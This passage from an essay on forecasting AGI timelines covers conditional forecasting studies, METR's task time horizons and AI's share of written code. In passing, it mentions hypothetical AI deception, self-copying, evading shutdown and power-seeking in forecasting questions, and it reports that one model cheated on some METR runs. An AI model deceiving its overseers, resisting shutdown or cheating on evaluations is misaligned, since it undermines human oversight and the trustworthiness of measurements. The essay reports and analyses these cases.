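B and C are both more likely to succeed under the fast view, which is why they are evidence and why they tend to succeed together. This correlation is harmless, but any correlation that remains once a view is assumed can lead to overcounting the evidence. One strong new model can raise benchmark scores, the share of code that AI writes, its developer's revenue and the number of people using AI at work, all in the same quarter and whichever view of AGI is correct. Four successes after one release are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Failures can cluster too, such as when a chip shortage holds everything back.

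A rough remedy is to group indicators by what drives them, count the most informative one in each group in full, and weight the others only by what they would add once that one's result is known. People may still disagree about the groups. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* points out that one forecaster can consider two questions redundant because they seem to share a single cause, while another considers each of them vital.

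### Asking experts for informative questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has made the best-known attempts to measure these quantities for AI. Its studies concern the risk that AI destroys humanity rather than the date of AGI, so their methods apply to AGI forecasts better than their rankings do.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) examined whether interviews could produce better forecasting questions than public forecasting websites do. They interviewed 21 experts, most of them specialists in AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events before 2100, usually at three dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change this probability. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview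 led to one of the most valuable questions.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. They adjusted thresholds where an outcome looked too certain, for the same reason that the hypothetical reader raised the revenue threshold. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute forecasting each question, then about 20 minutes on each of the 13 that survived this first round. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The researchers used those answers and each forecaster's overall estimate of extinction risk to calculate the risk if the event did not happen. They then calculated each question's value of information, meaning how far its answer is expected to move a forecaster's belief about extinction. They expressed this as a percentage of what the forecaster would gain by learning the final outcome itself.

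For comparison, the superforecasters did the same with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For questions resolving later, the factor was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

| Question | Chance, according to superforecasters | Value to superforecasters | Value to experts |
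|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | 33% | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2030, experts judge that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 39% | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2030, a top laboratory's AI turns out to have behaved deceptively, after a costly incident | 32% | 0.98% | 0.85% |
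| Popular question: AI passes a demanding Turing test before 2030 | 43% | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Popular question: AI matches human intelligence before 2040 | 53% | 0.14% | 4.19% |

All the values are small. To the superforecasters, even the best question in the table was worth less than 4% as much as knowing the answer, and that average depends on one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their extinction estimate a hundredfold if it happened. Of the other seven, three would not have changed their estimates and one would have lowered theirs. No two questions differed significantly in value. The comparison with the websites is also a little unfair, since people there choose questions because they find them interesting or important in themselves. Still, the study supports the view that deliberately looking for informative questions works better than taking the popular ones.

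The last row shows why the rankings should not be applied to AGI dates. Its question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, is close to asking when AGI will arrive. The superforecasters put the probability at about 50%, but learning the answer would barely have changed their forecasts of extinction. A forecaster interested in the date of AGI would have to repeat the exercise with that date as the final question.

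The researchers also tested how questions combine. Seven superforecasters considered all sixteen combinations of yes and no for four of the most informative questions. Their estimated risk of extinction rose to 10.7 times its starting level if all four events happened, and fell to 0.3 times if none did. If the events are instead treated as independent, multiplying the average increases the group had earlier given for each one yields a factor of about 1,400. Applied to the group's starting estimate of 0.94% in this survey, that factor would give a probability far above 100%. Part of the excess is explained by a single respondent who had pushed up two of those averages, but the events also overlap. One was AI unintentionally killing more than a million people, and another was developers shutting down an expensive AI because it had tried to gain power.

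Answering such questions may change the forecast. Between the main survey and the survey on combinations, two superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the news of the intervening months or the effort of thinking through sixteen scenarios. Many participants also struggled to give consistent answers. Their first answers implied that extinction together with some earlier event was more likely than extinction overall, which is impossible. A survey about AGI dates should check for such inconsistencies as people answer.

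The interviews and question writing took a lot of work, and less laborious methods may do nearly as well. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a small contest in 2023 in which people rated questions without knowing who or what had written them. On average, they rated questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative than those from the human contestants. Larger samples are also possible. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the study's most informative questions to the public, each paired with the question about extinction.

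### When both sides help to choose the questions

A question can be informative to one camp and irrelevant to its opponents. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues therefore had both camps look for questions together. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The final question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The median skeptic initially put the probability at 0.1%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%.

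Participants and researchers suggested about 250 events that might explain the gap. The researchers turned the most promising into questions, nearly all of which resolve by 2030. The table gives median answers for some of these questions. Value is again a percentage of the maximum value any question could have for the person answering.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: worried | Chance: skeptics | Value: worried | Value: skeptics |
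|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government requires testing of AI before release | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers say that their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
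| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| A question labelled "AI coding" | 65% | 70% | 0.48% | 0% |

The groups were furthest apart on mandatory testing, but learning the answer would not have changed the median member's estimate of catastrophe in either group. A useful indicator therefore has to be a near-term event that rival camps expect with different probabilities and that also bears on their main disagreement.

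An outsider might still learn something from the testing question. If the US did require testing, the worried group would have made the better forecast by a ratio of 8 to 1, and the outsider might trust its other forecasts a little more. How much more is unclear, and the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open whether the side that proves right about 2030 should be believed about 2100. For AGI dates, the inference is safer when the near-term prediction and the date come from the same reasoning, such as how fast AI speeds up research, than when the prediction requires a different skill, such as forecasting what Congress will do.

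The question about METR, then called ARC Evals, was the one that would bring most pairs of opponents closer together. Its answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair's estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

That pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, shows how the narrowing would happen. Blake, a skeptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20% and the chance that METR would find these abilities at 15%. Yael put them at 22.9% and 31.5%. If METR found the abilities, Yael's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, leaving them further apart. If it did not, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would stay at about 0.2%, so all the expected narrowing comes from this second case.

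Yael's forecast should stay at 22.9% on average under Yael's own probabilities for what METR will find, as the averaging rule requires, but fall to about 21% on average under Blake's. Blake can expect Yael's forecast to move toward Blake's only because they disagree about what METR will find.

By the end, the medians had moved to 0.12% and 20%, and several people who changed their minds credited news events rather than the discussion. The groups could summarise each other's best arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that seven years may be too short to reveal much about a risk that runs to 2100, and that better questions may exist. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if a single question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The researchers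 did not ask for forecasts conditional on several results at once, so nobody knows how far several surprising results together would have moved either group.

Another possible reason is that people interpret an indicator's wording differently. When asked what it would mean if an AI resisted shutdown, a worried person might picture a machine defying governments, while a skeptic might picture an odd laboratory result that technically met the criteria. Their conditional forecasts would then be about different events. Similarly, "AI automates half of AI research" could mean that half the researchers are unnecessary or that AI does their typing.

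Even the direction of an update can be unclear. In ten-minute forecasts, the median worried participant gave a 37% chance of catastrophe if AI caused two large and growing losses of life by 2030. In the version of the question that people spent about an hour on, the figure was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without any disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the lower figure mainly to how governments and the public might react to deadly accidents. Similarly, a dramatic demonstration of AI's abilities is evidence that AGI is near, but it could also lead to regulation that delays AGI, so the update depends on whether the forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown.

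By the end of the project, the two sides largely agreed that something like AGI would arrive this century. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The 5% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much near-term indicators can settle about AGI dates. Indicators could settle more about those dates, because a forecast of AGI by 2030 has strong implications for 2027, while a forecast about 2100 has hardly any.

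### What opposed camps expect alike

In July 2025, participants at a two-day workshop tried to find such implications directly. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, hosted the workshop. The participants included Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement and revised it with Larsen, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

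The statement depends on the term "strong AGI", which means AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Until it arrives, both camps expect AI to behave like a normal technology, automating some tasks while people switch to others and industries adopt it gradually. They expect automating part of AI research to speed up the whole, but not dramatically, because the remaining parts will limit the pace.

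Both camps also expect AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They think a single system could do so by 2027 or 2028 on every capability test in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, including Humanity's Last Exam and several sets of programming tasks. They also agree that AI might still fail at ordinary chores, and no one in either camp would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, it could not reliably book a flight to Paris through a normal website.

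Because the two camps share these expectations, much of the evidence people commonly cite barely helps decide between them. A record score on an existing benchmark has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the camps, and so does a video of an AI agent failing at an online checkout. Either can still count against other views, such as the claim that current methods would never reach that score.

However, agreement in words can hide a large difference in probabilities. Everyone who signed the statement thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland of *AI 2027* agreed "only barely", with medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. Suppose one camp gave strong AGI a 35% chance of arriving before 2029 and the other gave it 2%. Both could honestly sign the same statement, yet the arrival of strong AGI before 2029 would favour the first camp by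 more than 17 to 1, while its absence would favour the second by only 1.5 to 1.

Something similar may already have happened on a smaller scale. Signatories from both camps also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but in 2026 AI solved several famous open problems in mathematics. A result that both camps thought unlikely can still separate their views well if one gave it a 10% chance and the other 1%. The signatories published no probabilities, so nobody can calculate how much this result should move a reader from one camp toward the other.

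Kapoor and Narayanan first disagree with *AI 2027* about how closely test scores track useful work. They think that existing benchmarks measure real jobs badly, so an AI could outscore people at fixing software faults without being able to replace a software engineer. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap but considers it smaller, and treats some of METR's tests as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. An indicator for this dispute would follow the same kind of task in tests and in real work, for example by measuring how often working programmers accept code that has passed an automatic test. Rising scores with flat acceptance would support Kapoor and Narayanan, while a rise in acceptance soon after the rise in scores would support *AI 2027*.

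They also disagree about what happens once AI can do all of AI research. *AI 2027* forecasts that progress will then accelerate dramatically. Kapoor and Narayanan expect other limits to take over, such as the need for real-world data and feedback, and they doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory just by scaling current models. A reader of Asterisk raised an intermediate case, in which AI handles 60–70% of research tasks while people still supply the creative ideas. The statement implies only a modest speedup in that case. A large speedup while humans were still essential would go against what both camps wrote, but it would be far harder for Kapoor and Narayanan to explain.

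The signatories said they were still working together on measures that could distinguish the two futures early. Kapoor and Narayanan had already accepted that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively, with each generation of AI building a better one.

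## Task length and benchmark scores

Many arguments that AGI is close begin with a METR chart that plots AI models' time horizons against their release dates. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Horizons have grown at a fairly regular rate since 2019, so people extend the trend line until it reaches the task length they think AGI requires.

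### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the procedure has five steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can grade.
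2. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of their times, counting only successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions.
4. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores.
5. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and finds the lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

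The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, so a 50% horizon of eight hours goes with an 80% horizon of two hours.

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The people timed are contractors who know nothing about a project before they start, so their times are closer to a new hire's, and an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work. The 50% success rate mostly reflects differences between tasks. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and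 had mixed results on the rest.

### From a doubling time to a date

METR first estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, gives growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

Anyone who assumes a steady doubling time can turn it into a date with

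months to wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon).

The AI Futures Project relied on METR's trend to forecast its Automated Coder milestone. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Suppose the present 80% horizon is two hours and a working year has 2,000 hours. A one-year horizon is 1,000 times longer, which takes just under ten doublings, or about 40 months if each doubling takes four months. A three-year horizon takes another log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six more months. The project's full model is more complicated because it ties the required horizon to effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) rather than directly to the calendar.

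### Whether any horizon is long enough

Little evidence supports either one year or three. By August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

The argument for a finite threshold is that companies already divide large projects into pieces, so an AI that reliably completed year-long pieces could presumably handle most of a software department's work. The argument against it is that METR's tasks have complete instructions and a definite end, while a company's engineers use years of accumulated knowledge, negotiate with colleagues and decide what is worth building. A company might therefore still need its engineers even if an AI could finish any well-specified project, however long.

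People also disagree about whether the doubling time will shrink. Greenblatt argues that an AI that can notice and repair its own mistakes can keep working indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling should be easier than the one before. This question matters more than the choice between one year and three. The table continues the example of a two-hour starting horizon.

| Assumed trend | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a three-year horizon | Months to an unlimited horizon |
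|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 70 | 81 | Never |
| Doubling every 4 months | 40 | 46 | Never |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less | 26 | 28 | 40 |

Even a bend this mild means that the choice of threshold hardly affects the forecast date, because the last few doublings take so little time. A forecaster who thinks full automation requires an unlimited horizon can't get a date from the trend without the bend, because the horizon would never become unlimited.

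The evidence for a bend is mixed. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that shoots up to infinity. The later speedup looks more like a bend, but *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success. Companies could quickly increase spending on reinforcement learning while it was a small share of their computing budgets, so growth should slow once that share becomes large, probably in 2026 or 2027. Growth had neither slowed nor sped up further by November 2026, when the doubling time was still about 3.6 months, according to a report in The Information summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

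Part of the earlier growth in time horizons may come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This can't easily explain the growth since early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 already had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

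Such uncertainties are why the AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift.

### The newest measurements

| Model | When METR's result appeared | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11, 71 or more than 270 hours |
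| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026, with new tasks | About a working week |

The figures became less reliable as they grew. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so the result on one of them could change the estimate a lot. In May METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

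GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some runs, so its estimated time horizon depends on how those runs are scored. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. METR can now say more about the newest models, but it has to estimate how long people would need for work that takes weeks, and errors in human times carry over to the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) used METR's data to test how much such errors matter. A plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short,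 but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The main untested worry is that METR's strongest contractors may have attempted the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and mean that true growth is faster than measured.

A forecaster should therefore predict the doubling time rather than a particular number of hours. The question should also specify the version of the task suite and how to count cheating. When METR moved from version 1.0 to 1.1 in January 2026, the measured trend got faster, and that change alone could have decided a close question.

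### The choice of tasks

In spring 2026, Greenblatt was surprised that horizons on easily checked software tasks were about 20 times those on METR's suite, instead of the four times he had expected. In his essay for Redwood Research, he wrote that a ratio well over 100 was plausible. For easily checked tasks that need few new ideas, he put the 50% horizon somewhere between a month and several years, and the 90% horizon much lower.

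He uses "easily checked" to mean that the AI can measure its own progress with little effort. It writes a set of tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails and repeats, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Most of METR's tasks lack this feature. A program grades the result at the end, but the AI often can't check beforehand whether it has succeeded. Greenblatt had overlooked that easy checking helps both when a company trains the model and when the model does the work.

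Greenblatt used much the same setup on several kinds of project. On two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task, improving something that was already well optimised, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It chose poor ideas and spent most of its time on small adjustments. Greenblatt thinks better software around the model would only moderately narrow the gap between METR's suite and the easily checked projects, because most of the gap comes from the tasks.

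METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, where METR found similar growth but very different horizons.

Models have much shorter horizons on real work inside AI companies than on METR's suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons from company data with those the same models would probably have on METR's suite, which Naam inferred from their scores on a broad index of benchmarks. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. In the spring, Greenblatt had estimated that the gap between METR's suite and typical company tasks was only a factor of two or three.

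Some of Naam's gap may come from impossible tasks. METR's contractors have usually shown that a task can be done, but a researcher may hand an agent an experiment that cannot work. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, but only 59% to reach 50%. The 50% figures are therefore a fairer comparison, and the gap between them is also large. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is a tenth or less of the working week measured for GPT-6 Astra on METR's newest tasks, although the models and the mix of work may differ.

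With a doubling time of four months, each of these choices can be expressed as a delay:

| Choice | Ratio of horizons | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring three years instead of one | 3 | 6 months |
| Systematic error in human times (ErnestScribbler) | 2.3 either way | 5 months either way |
| Easily checked software instead of METR's suite (Greenblatt) | 20 | 17 months earlier |
| OpenAI's internal work instead of METR's suite, at 80% (Naam) | 33 | 20 months later |

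The easily checked projects and OpenAI's internal work therefore give dates about three years apart for the same horizon. Since the Automated Coder concerns a company's own engineering, the internal tasks match it better, even though outsiders can't inspect them. Easily checked projects matter to the forecast mainly if doing them very well speeds up AI research, and Greenblatt thinks little of that research currently consists of such tasks.

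### What a high benchmark score shows

Ordinary benchmarks have a ceiling too, and most also lack a scale in hours. A larger problem for AGI forecasts is that people with rival views often expect the same scores. The slow scenario in Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* already included "ever-more-impressive results" on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR uses in its suite. A record score therefore barely distinguishes it from his fast scenario. In the slow scenario, the gains stayed within neatly packaged problems with right and wrong answers. Newman did count clearly superhuman scores as a possible sign of the fast scenario, but he also wanted to see gains on work without clear answers.

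Newman's slow scenario predicted that AI would find it especially hard to progress on problems that take people more than a few hours, because it would lack the necessary judgment and higher-level strategy. METR's working-week figure contradicts this for checkable tasks, so the rise in time horizons is evidence against the slow scenario that FrontierMath scores could not have provided.

The slow scenario better matches results on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index of benchmark scores.

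### Famous open problems

An unsolved problem avoids some weaknesses of a benchmark, since no model can have memorised the answer. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, found by working with Claude. AI had already solved several other famous problems that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's verdict that the proof "seems to be solid, but we're not sure what it tells us".

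The result seems to be very strong evidence against the missing-breakthrough view. People who hold that view often say that current training can't provide original insight. The best mathematicians had failed to find a proof for more than 160 years, so finding one surely required ideas that were not in any textbook. Further scaling and reinforcement learning were apparently enough to supply those ideas, or at least to help a mathematician find them. AI has also made discoveries outside mathematics. *The Wire* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with very little prompting, took 22 minutes to identify who had made an anonymous sketchbook from 1808, and found a new archival source in the process.

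Defenders of the view can answer that they always expected scaling to improve AI at well-defined tasks, and that mathematics is the most well-defined work. The statement to prove is exact, a computer can check each step, and failed attempts use only computing power. A model can prove a theorem without having to learn a job over several months or decide what is worth doing when nobody can check the decision. A mathematician also took part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof is weaker evidence about AI working alone.

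Both sides have a point, because "missing breakthrough" covers at least two claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone at the start of 2026 gave 40% to the claim that scaling is enough, 30% to the claim that AI lacks original insight, and 30% to the claim that it can't learn on the job. Suppose they also put the chance of a proof this important by the end of the year at 20% if scaling is enough, 1% if AI lacks insight, and 10% if it can't learn on the job. After the proof, they should raise the scaling claim to about 71% and lower the insight claim to 3% and the learning claim to 27%. The missing-breakthrough view falls from 60% to about 29%, and nearly all of the drop comes from the insight claim.

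The open problems are therefore better evidence than benchmark scores. They also undermine one of Greenblatt's reasons for caution, that AI does much worse when a task requires clever ideas. But they provide little evidence about judgment, which he considered a separate weakness and expected to improve more slowly.

### Results that would still separate the views

In its November update, METR tested models' judgment. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

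Forecasters disagree about how soon this will change. Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. It would need excellent research taste, meaning skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. When they adjusted their model to fit recent estimates of the pace of AI research, the typical result was that AI already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026. In the spring, Greenblatt thought matching the top human experts was at least several years away at the current rate. METR's result fits his estimate better, though METR tested public models and the companies have stronger ones.

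METR could repeat the evaluation-design test in a form that makes a good forecasting question:

> By 31 December 2027, will METR's staff judge AI-designed evaluations useful at least half as often as evaluations designed by human researchers? The staff must judge at least 20 of each without knowing who designed them. If METR publishes no such comparison by 31 March 2028, one by another outside organisation on the same terms counts instead. If there is none, the question is void.

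Comparing AI with people matters because METR's staff may reject most human proposals too. Someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 might put the chance of a Yes at 85%, and someone who thinks AI still needs a breakthrough in judgment might put it at 20%. A Yes would then favour the first person's view by about 4 to 1, and a No would favour the second's by more than 5 to 1.

METR's tasks don't test learning on the job, because each one starts from scratch. To test it, an organisation could give an AI and several newly hired engineers the same hundred tasks, in the same order, on a large body of code that none of them had seen. The engineers should get faster and make fewer mistakes as they learn the code. If the AI improved as much as they did, without anyone retraining it by hand, the missing-breakthrough view would lose its best remaining example. If the AI started ahead but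 the engineers overtook it by the hundredth task, the view would be much more plausible than the mathematical results suggest.

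## Share of code written by AI and the speed of programmers

In March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the main design decisions. But he didn't say whose code he meant or what counted as code, so people could disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

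### Whose code, and which code

Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took Amodei's prediction to cover all the code that anyone produces. On that reading, it was clearly wrong. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded after six months that the prediction had not come true, but noted that AI's share of code would be hard to measure across whole industries.

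In October 2025 Greenblatt tried a more generous reading, under which Amodei meant only Anthropic's own code. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he estimated that AI was writing about half of the lines merged into the company's shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if he also counted useful unmerged code, such as single-use scripts. He left out code that models produce during their own training, because no employee would otherwise have written it.

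That same month, Amodei said in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Asked whether AI was writing 90% of all the company's code, he said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". Greenblatt concluded that the prediction had failed on the most natural reading and would probably come true nine to 15 months after Amodei made it. He estimated that Amodei had implied a 65% chance of success within six months, and that he himself would have put the chance of failure at a little over twice Amodei's implied 35%.

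Anthropic's informal statements continued to give higher figures than its measurements. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Five months later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the measured share at just over 80% of lines merged in May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The measured figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's code and ordinary software generates some of the other lines. Executives who say 90% or more are including scripts and experiments. On the stricter count of merged lines, Anthropic still couldn't show 90% after 14 months, although the true share may have been close.

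Google reported a similar rise in the share of its new code generated by AI, from 50% in autumn 2025 to 75% in April 2026, with engineers approving the code (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026).

Programmers at large were well behind. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) surveyed over 15,000 professional developers between May and July about the code they had produced the month before. On average, they said that AI agents had written 47% of it entirely, and that they had written 38% with some help from AI and 27% by hand. These add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges instead of exact numbers. Scaling the total down to 100% puts the agents' share at about 42%, and even adding all the AI-assisted code gives only 76%. About 22% of developers had agents write more than four-fifths of their code. That proportion was about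 twice as high in Japan, China and South Korea as in Europe. Japanese and European programmers can buy the same tools, so the share reflects people's habits as well as what AI can do.

An average over developers also differs from an average over lines, because people who rely on agents tend to produce more code. JetBrains found that agents write 84% of the code of one group, about 31% of developers, and much less of everyone else's. If each developer in that group produced eight times as many lines as each developer outside it, agents would write about 72% of all lines. The true figure could be higher, because GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, received about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. If people still made as many commits by hand as in 2025, those would be only about 7% of the new total. But METR (2026)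 put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits at about 4% in February, so either AI's share rose very suddenly or many AI-written commits appear under people's names. One year after Amodei's prediction, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) allowed that AI might well be generating more than 90% of new lines, but still called his remarks too facile.

| Code that counts | Evidence | Did AI's share reach 90%? |
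|---|---|---|
| Lines merged at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Not by the deadline; possibly by mid-2026 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Perhaps, at about the right time |
| New code at Google | 50% in autumn 2025, 75% in April 2026 | No |
| The average professional's code | About 47% in mid-2026 | No |
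| All commits on GitHub | 14 times the 2025 rate by mid-2026 | Perhaps, about nine months late |

AI's share is much smaller when counted in tasks instead of lines. For example, Anthropic said Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development in September 2026. A forecaster using code share should name the company and the month, count only merged lines, and require a published measurement with a stated method.

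### Why the share stops being informative

Once AI writes nearly all of a company's code, that share can't rise much further, but AI can still become far more useful. This follows from Amdahl's law, because writing code is only part of a programmer's job.

Suppose an engineer would spend 100 hours on a project without AI: 40 writing code, 20 reviewing and testing it, and 40 on other work, such as design, meetings and working out what users need. Suppose also that AI makes writing code ten times faster, including the time the engineer spends giving it instructions.

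| Stage | AI's share of the code | Hours writing | Hours reviewing | Hours on the rest | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 1x |
| AI writes half the code | 50% | 22 | 20 | 40 | 82 | 1.2x |
| AI writes all the code | 100% | 4 | 20 | 40 | 64 | 1.6x |
| AI also halves the reviewing | 100% | 4 | 10 | 40 | 54 | 1.9x |
| AI also halves the rest | 100% | 4 | 10 | 20 | 34 | 2.9x |

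AI's share of the code reaches 100% when the engineer is 1.6 times as fast, and it stays there while the speedup nearly doubles. The speedup can also fall while the share stays at 100%. If AI's code took 50% longer to review, the total in the third row would rise from 64 hours to 74, and the speedup would drop to 1.35x.

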